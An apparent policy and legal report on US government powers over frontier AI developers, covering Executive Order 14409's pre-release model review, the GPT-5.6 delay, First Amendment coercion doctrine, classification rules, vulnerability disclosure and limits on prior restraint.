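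| Demands for information (same Act, section 705) | The President, through agencies | A need for information to administer the Act | Reports, records and testimony | Cannot delay or change a model |
| IEEPA | The President, mostly through the Treasury | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Ending dealings that involve foreign interests | Domestic business; informational materials |
| Rules on foreign adversaries' technology | Commerce Department | A security risk from an adversary's technology | Blocking or changing a deal | Technology from American developers |
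| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Secretary of Defense | A risk of sabotage by an adversary | Exclusion from contracts for national security systems | A contractor's unrelated business |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Heads of federal agencies | A risk that any person may sabotage or manipulate a product | Exclusion from an agency's technology contracts | Sales to private customers |

Some critics think the government now has, in practice, a general power over AI developers. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He pointed to the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic, the June export order and the government's unpublished review of new models. He conceded that none of these amounts to licensing on its own, but argued that together they do.

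This overstates the law. Suppose an American-owned company with no government contracts and no foreign customers or staff is about to release a model that can break into banks. The government could demand its test results and insist on buying the model before anyone else. It could also bar the company from government contracts, but the company does not want any. None of the powers in the table, even in combination, would clearly let the government order more testing, better safeguards or a delay.

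Conner is more convincing about how the powers work in practice, because no leading developer resembles that company. The large ones have foreign customers and engineers, and many sell to the government. Officials can threaten such a company's revenue in one dispute to win a concession in another. Anthropic won in California, but it waited four weeks for Lin's first order and six months for her final one, and a smaller company might have given in during that time.

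The D.C. Circuit's ruling could increase this leverage. If a supplier is a risk because it trains its model to refuse some requests and nobody can fully predict its behavior, then every frontier developer is a risk. An agency could then exclude almost any of them, though it would still have to give reasons that a court could review. The threat of exclusion would matter far more to a company that depends on military contracts than to one that sells mostly to consumers, regardless of how dangerous their models were.

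## When does a voluntary request become an order?

Under Supreme Court rulings, a government request violates the First Amendment when officials back it with a threat, even a veiled one, in order to suppress speech. The Court has applied this rule to officials who pressured booksellers and insurers, but no court has applied it to the release of an AI model. In June 2026, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 for about two weeks at the government's request. No public evidence shows that officials threatened the company, though the Commerce Department had just forced a competitor's models offline.

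### The review in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a new model, but Trump turned it down because he thought so long a wait would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The final version allows up to 30 days. Its text in the Federal Register outlines a procedure that developers can choose to join:

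1. The developer approaches the government and asks whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is covered, after consulting CISA's director and White House advisers.
3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The agencies must protect the company's secrets.
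4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early. A power company might use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own network.

The order has no step at which officials approve or reject a model. It also sets no time limit on the period when only trusted partners have access, because the 30 days come before that period. Officials who want to slow a public release can therefore ask for the period to be longer without exceeding any deadline.

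Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any intention to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models, but this gives developers limited protection. The disclaimer covers only the part of the order about model review, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. A further clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer that thought officials were running a licensing scheme would have to sue under some other law.

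### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to turn this outline into a working framework. On 3 August, a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business site Yicai.

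Three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers. Almost everything known about its contents comes from people who attended the August meetings or heard about them, and who spoke to reporters anonymously.

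Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) adds that the capabilities in question are hacking and cybersecurity. Ramkumar's sources expected the definition to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but possibly not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX.

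During the 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment. Few employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, but it also means that a company will probably have to postpone a planned launch if testers find a problem.

De Mooy (2026) pointed out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nobody outside the process knows when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when the time runs out. The Brennan Center thought a developer could apparently release its model at that point, but would know that it risked legal and financial trouble.

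The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, and expressly does not restrict them after release. On the day of the meetings, officials told companies they were considering whether to include open models later (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft have argued that open models strengthen competition and help defenders, and that early restrictions would leave the market to a few companies with closed models.

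The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, even though those benefits are real. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release is more useful for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. Even without the exemption, the framework would not help with Chinese open models, because it depends on companies that want to stay in the government's "good graces", as a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

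### The Clayton task force

In August the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, led the review jointly with the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. The NSA also wanted a large part in it. Its deputy director said that month that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

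On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the new AI task force, which he called the "Super Intelligence Force". It reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence*, 2026), as well as Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

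The task force had started work by mid-October, with a 120-day deadline. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The task force cannot punish a company that ignores this warning, but AI executives are likely to take its requests seriously because its members have such powers in their other jobs. Bessent's department enforces sanctions, Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and Michael wrote the memorandum that the Pentagon used to justify blacklisting Anthropic.

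### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026, when the framework was still five weeks from completion. Instead it announced a limited preview for a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The company said it had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities beforehand, and that they had asked it to limit the release. Chief executive Sam Altman called this limit "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to release the model generally as fast as possible. Adam Conner collected these statements in his article for the Center for American Progress.

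The government's role in choosing customers is less clear. OpenAI's statement suggests only that officials knew who the partners were, but 高 wrote that officials had to approve each partner individually. That would go further than the joint selection described in the order.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The restriction had lasted twelve days. The government did not publish its request or its test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials found a danger and OpenAI fixed it, or whether officials just wanted more time to look for one.

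### Reports of other models

There may have been other cases. On 6 December, Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and reported that the administration had also asked laboratories to pause some research on breaking encryption.

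VandeHei did not name the models or his sources, or explain how an agency had "rejected" a model when the order gives it no power to do so. Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 may be three of the models he meant, in which case his report would add little to what was already public. If he meant models the public has never heard of, the review is much stricter than the order suggests.

Two days later the NSA told Axios that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It described its work as helping companies defend themselves against foreign spies. This denial does not address whether the NSA asked for a particular model to be delayed, since an agency could do that and still believe that it was not holding back technology as a whole.

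### What the Supreme Court counts as coercion

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) was about a Rhode Island commission that tried to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions and that the police had the lists. A police officer would then visit to ask what the distributor had done. One wholesaler stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued.

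The commission argued that it had only given advice, which the wholesaler was free to ignore. It had no power to ban a book or fine anyone. But the Court ruled against the commission, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The ruling still allowed officials to give a distributor genuine advice about how to comply with the law.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to a financial regulator. After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, who supervised insurance companies in New York, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. According to the NRA, which campaigns for gun rights, she told them she would overlook other violations of insurance law if they stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. The Court said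 officials may try to persuade private parties, but may not coerce them in order "to punish or suppress views that the government disfavors".

To tell persuasion from coercion, the Court looked at four factors that lower courts had used:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient understood the message as a threat
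- whether the official referred to adverse consequences for refusing

No single factor decides a case. The question is whether a reasonable person would understand the whole exchange as a threat of government action.

### Was the GPT-5.6 request coercive?

**Words and tone** slightly favour the government, because OpenAI and Altman both called it a request and neither complained of threats. The evidence is limited because the Rhode Island commission was also polite, and the officials' own words to OpenAI have never become public.

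**Regulatory authority.** There was no licensing system for AI models, so no agency could refuse to license GPT-5.6. But the Commerce Department could have tried to use export controls against OpenAI, as it had against Anthropic two weeks earlier. If Commerce officials took part in the request, this factor would clearly help OpenAI. It might help even if only the NSA took part, since the Rhode Island commission also relied on others to carry out its threats.

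**How OpenAI understood the request.** OpenAI changed its plans at the last moment, and Altman was plainly unhappy about it. Conner is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. That is very likely true, but OpenAI could have known about the risk and still agreed with the request on its merits. It has never said publicly that it felt threatened. Other evidence concerns the industry more generally. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the government's review would be risky, especially if someone later raised safety concerns about the model.

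**Adverse consequences.** There is no public evidence that any official mentioned a penalty. But a threat can be implicit, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that after the Anthropic order no official needed to state one. Government lawyers would answer that an action against one company does not turn every later request to its competitors into a threat. If it did, they would say, a regulator that had once used its powers could no longer make informal requests.

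On this evidence, a court would probably find that OpenAI received a request, not an order. A single email mentioning export controls could change that finding.

Even with such an email, OpenAI would have trouble showing that officials violated the First Amendment. Vullo allegedly wanted to punish the NRA for its political views, and the Rhode Island commission objected to what was in the books. Officials who worry that a model can break into networks are not obviously trying to suppress a view. Courts have also not decided whether releasing a model is protected speech. If it is not, OpenAI would have to argue instead that officials acted without authority from Congress. But courts can normally review only an agency's final decisions, which have legal consequences, and a request that a company may lawfully refuse has none.

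### Why companies that comply rarely sue

A lawsuit over GPT-5.6 would probably have outlasted the twelve-day restriction, leaving the judge with no restriction left to block. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over Fable 5 also outlasted the restriction on that model.

The company could not expect compensation either. People can sue state officials for damages under a civil rights law from 1871. The NRA sued Vullo under that law, but in 2025 an appeals court held that she was immune because it had not been clear enough at the time that her conduct was illegal. No equivalent statute covers federal officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against them for retaliating against speech.

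A company that complies also weakens its case, because the government can point to the agreement as proof that the company acted freely. If the company refused and officials punished it, a judge could examine the punishment. But the same officials will soon examine its next model, and it may also want a contract or their intelligence about foreign spies, so good relations with them are worth a twelve-day delay.

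The same reasoning may explain why Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation but not over the export order, which it could hope to end by negotiation.

Customers and researchers have less to lose by suing, but *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes it difficult for them. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms such as Facebook to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They had to show that the government had probably caused their injury and would probably do so again, but the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure.

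A software company that had to wait for GPT-5.6 could meet part of this test more easily than the social media users could, because Altman had said publicly that OpenAI planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request. But the company would still have to show that it was likely to suffer the same injury again, which would be hard without knowing which models officials were reviewing. Under *Murthy*, a listener also needs a specific connection to a speaker to sue when officials silence that speaker, so someone who was merely curious about GPT-5.6 would have no case.

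### Licensing or cooperation?

Conner thinks the government's treatment of AI companies amounts to de facto licensing, and he calls the review voluntary "in name only". He worries most about favouritism. Without public rules, the government could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor in which the President's family had invested. He has no evidence that officials have done either, but the public would have no reliable way of finding out if they had.

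This criticism comes from free-market advocates as well as the left. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute described the framework to Semafor as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called it a system of soft compliance, in which companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides a model is a security risk.

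There is still a good case for flexible cooperation. The GPT-5.6 request caused far less disruption than the order against Anthropic, because trusted partners could use the model from the first day and everyone else waited less than two weeks. Informal requests also let officials respond to what a particular model can do, whereas a fixed legal threshold soon goes out of date. De Mooy noted that developers can stay below a limit on computing power and then improve the model cheaply with further training. She accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. Although VandeHei described a secret regime, he thought the government's handling of the encryption problem was "smart, proactive thinking".

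These are good reasons to let officials use judgement, but not to hide the basic rules from companies and the public. De Mooy pointed out that export controls have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, and let a company release its model after the 30 days unless they invoke a specific legal power.

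Conner's term "licensing" still overstates the law, and most developers will probably never hear from the NSA. The term is more accurate for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fable 5 is the nearest thing to a public test of what happens to a company that refuses. According to the officials, Anthropic declined to hold the model back, and the export order followed three days after the release.

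## Why do agencies keep their responses private?

Agencies keep some responses private because the law forbids officials to reveal them, and others because officials think publicity would do harm. The law protects classified information, intelligence sources and companies' confidential data, but it does not generally require officials to hide that they have asked a company to delay or change a product. Security research supports keeping the technical details of a danger secret for a short time. It gives much less support for keeping them secret for long, or for hiding that the danger exists.

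### How information becomes classified

The main rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed. An official can classify information for the first time only if it meets four conditions:

1. The official has the authority to classify. The President, the Vice President and designated agency heads have it, and can delegate it in writing.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or produced it, or had someone else produce it.
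3. The information belongs to a listed category. These include cryptology, intelligence sources, weapons of mass destruction, and weaknesses in systems that matter to national security.
4. The official reasonably expects that unauthorised disclosure would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage determines the level. "Confidential" means damage, "Secret" means serious damage and "Top Secret" means exceptionally grave damage.

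An analyst who summarises a classified report copies its classification markings onto the summary, and needs no special authority to do so. One decision to classify the NSA's test of hacking ability can therefore make hundreds of later documents about the test secret.

Officials must not classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify something, they must leave it unclassified. When they do classify something, they must set a date for the classification to end, normally within 25 years. Anyone who lawfully holds classified information can challenge its classification, but outsiders have to ask for a review or file a freedom-of-information request, often without knowing what to ask for.

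Judges seldom overrule officials on these questions. Government lawyers often rely on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear submarines when the Navy denied him a security clearance, mainly because of his criminal record. The Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's judgement about his clearance. It added that the President's power to control national security information comes primarily from the Constitution, and that courts are reluctant to intrude on military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

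Officials have sometimes quoted the case without that last condition. Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress examined how judges had used the case in more than 180 decisions, and concluded that it gives the President no exclusive power over classified information (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2009). Fisher (2009) pointed out in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* that the dispute was originally about what Congress had intended in a statute. Congress could therefore probably require agencies to publish more about their reviews of AI models, though a President might object to revealing particular secrets.

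### Can officials classify a company's own discovery?

If a company uses its own money and staff to find a dangerous ability in its own model, the government usually cannot classify the finding. The government neither owns nor controls it, so the second condition for classification is not met. Some federal rules have made this explicit by barring officials from classifying the product of private research unless it reveals classified information the developer had received or the government acquires a proprietary interest in it.

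The answer changes when the government contributes something.

| Information | Can officials classify it? |
|---|---|
| A developer's own test results | No, as long as the work is wholly private |
| The NSA's analysis of those results | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
| Research that a company does under a government contract | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
| A model's score on the NSA's classified test | Probably, because the government runs the test |
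| A nuclear weapon design that a model produces | A separate statute restricts this kind of information, and may apply even to private work |

An agency may also treat its own copy of a company's finding as secret. An older policy on software flaws, which the U.S. government (2015) released with parts blacked out, required agencies to classify or specially handle flaws that private companies had reported to them. This restricted the agencies' staff, but the company could still publish what it had found.

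A company's engineers may find it harder to discuss their work once they accept a classified briefing. Suppose they discover a flaw in software for power stations, and the NSA then tells them that a military radar has the same flaw. They can still discuss the power stations but not the radar. If they later find a similar flaw on their own, they may struggle to prove that the briefing didn't help them, so a company would be wise to keep a dated record of what it knew before the briefing.

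### Other secrets that officials must keep

Congress requires the Director of National Intelligence to protect intelligence sources and methods, such as a spy or a way of reading a foreign ministry's email, from unauthorised disclosure. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court interpreted "source" broadly. The CIA had paid universities and private researchers to study ways of controlling human behaviour, and the Court let it withhold the researchers' names even if it had not promised them secrecy. An AI company that tells the NSA about foreign attempts to steal its model could probably count as a source, which would give the agency a legal reason not to reveal that the two had spoken.

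Disclosing communications intelligence is a crime under 18 U.S.C. 798, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The statute covers classified information about codes, code-breaking equipment and the interception of messages, including what an agency learned by intercepting them. It applies to anyone who knowingly and wilfully reveals such information to an unauthorised person, including an AI company's employee as well as an NSA analyst. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the disclosure did any damage. An NSA official who learned about a dangerous model from an intercepted message would therefore need the agency's approval before warning the public.

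The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, bars federal employees from revealing a company's confidential business information without legal authority. An employee who does so can go to prison for up to a year and must lose the job. The Act would probably have prevented an official from publishing OpenAI's confidential test results for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI could still have published them or given the government permission to do so. The Act also did not clearly prevent officials from publishing their own request to limit the release, which OpenAI had already announced.

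The law also requires secrecy for only part of the government's framework for reviewing new models. The hacking test is classified, but officials could presumably have published much of what they told companies in August about the framework.

### What officials fear from publicity

Officials often worry that a warning will show attackers where to look. Good evidence supports this worry when the warning describes a particular flaw. In *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș (2012) used data from 11 million computers to study flaws that hackers had exploited before anyone announced them. After the announcements, attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000. However, hackers had already been using the flaws in secret for about ten months on average, so victims had not been safe while the flaws remained unannounced.

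Publicity also makes software companies fix flaws faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made a company almost two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Many security researchers therefore use a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately and publish later, usually once a fix is available or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

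This research supports a short period of secrecy with a fixed end, but it applies less to general warnings. A competent hacker would get little practical help from a statement that a new model is unusually good at breaking into networks, because hackers already expect new models to be better, but would get a great deal from a description of how to get around the model's safeguards.

Agencies also fear that a warning will reveal what they can do. In 1927, for example, the British government justified breaking off relations with Moscow by publishing Soviet telegrams that its code-breakers had read. The Soviets switched to a code that the British could not break, and Britain lost one of its best sources of intelligence.

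An agency can sometimes protect its sources and methods by publicizing a danger without explaining how it found it. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and publicly took credit when Microsoft released the fix. This revealed that the NSA looks for flaws in Windows, but that was already widely known. A warning is much more likely to expose a source if it could only have come from one intercepted conversation.

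Officials may also worry that disclosure would hurt markets or cause panic. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007) found that software makers lost about 0.6% of their market value, on average, when someone announced a flaw in one of their products. That loss is too small to justify hiding a serious danger, and investors are entitled to react to bad news. Sociologists who study disasters have found that mass panic is rare and that people usually respond to clear warnings fairly sensibly.

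Banks are a harder case because customers who expect others to withdraw their money have good reason to withdraw first. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to take out $42 billion in one day in March 2023. If officials learned that an AI model could break into a particular bank's systems, they would have a strong argument for not naming the bank until it had fixed the problem, but a weaker one for keeping quiet about the model after that.

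### Would companies stop reporting?

Officials also depend on companies to tell them about dangers, and a company may keep quiet if it expects a lawsuit or bad press. Congress responded to this problem with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, usually abbreviated CISA 2015 (not to be confused with the agency CISA).

The Act protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe a threat or a security flaw. CISA's *Non-Federal Entity Guidance* (2024) gives the example of a software publisher that has found a flaw in its own product. A company can share such information for a cybersecurity purpose even if another law would otherwise forbid it, but must first remove personal details it knows are unrelated to the threat.

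The company's legal protection depends partly on which agency it tells. If it uses the Department of Homeland Security's system, nobody can sue it for sharing the information. It generally does not get this protection if it goes directly to another agency, such as the NSA, even if that agency immediately passes the information to Homeland Security. The company is still exempt from antitrust law, and the information is still exempt from public-records laws. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, agencies must withhold the information "without discretion" from people who request it. Officials may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, though they may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules.

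These protections still allow officials to warn the public, often without exposing the company that reported the threat. Agencies may use the information to protect computers, and the Homeland Security system passes threats on to other participants without naming the source, unless the company agrees to be named.

The Act fits AI less well. A method of defeating a model's safeguards might count as a threat indicator, but a test showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon probably would not. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about cyber threats, thinks the current definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to report. He would still like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

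Congress has let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse more than once. The Act first expired on 1 October 2025, and lawmakers revived it that November for a few months (McDonald Hopkins' *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*). In February 2026 President Trump signed a renewal that ran until 30 September and covered the earlier gaps. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the September budget law would move the expiry date to 11 December. In early December the Act was therefore still in force, but it would expire within days unless Congress acted.

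The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the information sharing law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants Congress to first ban officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. On 1 November, 35 business groups urged Congress to pass the ten-year version, arguing that AI systems can now find and exploit flaws "at machine speed" (Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

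The lapses offer a rough test of whether companies would stop reporting without legal protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that companies might become less willing to share information. But Daniel told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. Companies may also have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection. The fear of losing reports is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the business groups' letter suggests.

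### Deciding whether to reveal a software flaw

When an agency discovers a software flaw that the maker does not know about, it can tell the maker, who will fix the flaw and protect everyone who uses the software. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on foreign governments or investigate criminals. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the interests of different agencies.

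The White House published the rules, called a charter, in November 2017, after criticism that hackers had launched major attacks using flaws the government had withheld (Inside Privacy's *White House releases vulnerability equities policy and processes*). The charter sets out these steps:

1. An agency that finds a new flaw, not yet publicly known, reports it to the process's secretariat, which the NSA runs. The agency recommends revealing the flaw or keeping it.
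2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies that have an interest in the flaw say within five business days whether they agree. If they do not, their experts have seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. The Equities Review Board decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a vote. An agency that objects can appeal to the National Security Council.
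5. If the board decides to reveal the flaw, the government tells the maker, where possible within seven business days. If it decides to keep the flaw, it must look at the decision again every year.

Ten bodies sit on the board: the departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and Defense, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The mix matters because the Commerce Department, for example, has more reason than the CIA to care about an American software company's customers.

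The board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, whether others are likely to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work and whether agencies could get the same information another way. It also considers possible damage to relations with industry and with other countries. The board can choose a middle course, such as telling companies how to protect themselves without explaining the flaw.

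The chance that someone else will find the flaw is hard to estimate. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied a private collection of more than 200 flaws and estimated that outsiders would discover about 6% of them within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked mostly at browsers and phones and put the figure at 15% to 20%. Both estimates predate today's AI models. If thousands of people can now ask the same model to search the same software, they will probably find the same flaws much sooner, which weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret.

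The charter has large exceptions. An agency need not put a flaw through the normal process if an agreement with a partner or a sensitive operation rules that out. The agency reports such flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are. The details of the exceptions are classified. Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised the exception for flaws that agencies obtain under non-disclosure agreements because such agreements "are reportedly very common in this area" (Dark Reading's *White House releases new charter for using, disclosing security vulnerabilities*).

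In 2016, the FBI paid an outside company to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. It bought the use of a tool that exploited a flaw in the phone, but not the technical details. The FBI then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it did not know enough about it.

The exception could also matter for frontier models. Suppose a developer lets the NSA examine an unreleased model, and the model finds hundreds of flaws in common software. The NSA would normally have to submit them, but its agreement with the developer might prevent that. Even without such an agreement, a board designed to meet monthly might not keep up. The process covers only flaws in computer systems, and the government has published no similar procedure for deciding when to reveal a dangerous ability in an AI model.

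Outsiders can judge the results only roughly. In its first public count, the government said it had revealed 39 flaws to software makers or the public in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had considered in earlier years. It did not say how many it kept secret. Andi Wilson of the think tank New America welcomed the charter but worried that it relied on executive action alone (FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017)). Congress has since required annual reports on the process, but a President can still change most of the rules without a vote in Congress.

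### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The NSA has never publicly confirmed that it made the tool, but former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. They described the intelligence it produced as extraordinary, and said some staff had worried about what would happen if the tool got out.

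In early 2017 the NSA learned that someone had stolen EternalBlue, and it warned Microsoft about the flaw the tool exploited. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online.

On 12 May North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. In June Russian military hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

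The NSA kept the Windows flaw secret for too long. Hundreds of millions of computers ran Windows, including those of the US government and its allies, and an attacker who had the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw could do enormous harm. The agency could not be sure of keeping the tool safe, and it lost it. An earlier warning would have given people years to install the fix instead of two months.

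Earlier disclosure would not have prevented all of the damage. Most of WannaCry's victims had not installed an available fix for their version of Windows, and NotPetya also used stolen passwords to spread to computers that did have the fix. The NSA would also have lost valuable intelligence, though nobody outside the government can judge how valuable. These points suggest that the decision was difficult at first, but they do not justify waiting until after a theft.

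### The duty to warn people in danger

Intelligence agencies do have to give warnings in one situation. Intelligence Community Directive 191, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, applies when an agency has credible and specific information that someone is about to deliberately kill, seriously injure or kidnap a person. The agency must warn the intended victim, American or not, or whoever is responsible for protecting that person. If officials are unsure whether the threat is serious enough, they should lean towards warning.

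In March 2024 the United States told Russia that terrorists were planning an attack in Moscow, and its embassy publicly advised Americans to avoid concerts. About two weeks later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall there. The White House said it had shared the information under its duty-to-warn policy, even though relations with Russia were extremely bad. Officials gave a useful warning without publishing how they knew.

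A senior officer can waive the duty to warn, for example if the victim already knows about the threat or if a warning would unduly endanger American staff, sources or methods. The directive therefore gives considerable weight to protecting secrets, even when a life is at stake.

The duty to warn would rarely apply to a frontier model. If the NSA learned that a terrorist was using a model to kill patients by sabotaging a particular hospital's ventilators, it would have to warn the hospital, unless a senior officer waived the duty. But stealing money or data does not count as a threat to life. A newly discovered ability to attack hospitals in general would not count either, because nobody has yet chosen a victim.

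## Can the government forbid a company or researcher to publish?

The government can rarely stop companies or researchers from publishing their own findings. The First Amendment makes orders that forbid speech in advance, called prior restraints, very hard to defend in court. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the ban lasted less than seven months. For AI, the protection is strongest for a research paper and weakest for a model's weights. Courts have barely considered whether it covers access to a model on a company's servers.

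### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the New York Times began publishing a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, which a former government analyst had copied. The Nixon administration sued the Times and then the Washington Post to stop them. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers about two weeks after the first lawsuit.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule from *Bantam Books*, the Rhode Island case about objectionable books, that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against it. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court held that the government had not overcome this presumption. The justices agreed on little else, writing six concurring opinions and three dissents, according to Fornieri's *New York Times Co. v. United States*.

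Lawyers usually take the test from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence in the Supreme Court case *New York Times Co. v. United States*. Stewart believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the country, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people." Only one other justice joined his opinion, but later courts have treated the test as a good guide to what the government must prove.

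The test applies only to orders issued before publication. Justice Byron White, who joined Stewart's opinion, warned that the government might still prosecute a newspaper afterwards. Several justices in the majority also pointed out that Congress had passed no law authorising judges to block this kind of publication, though the government did have such a law in its next big case.

### The hydrogen bomb article

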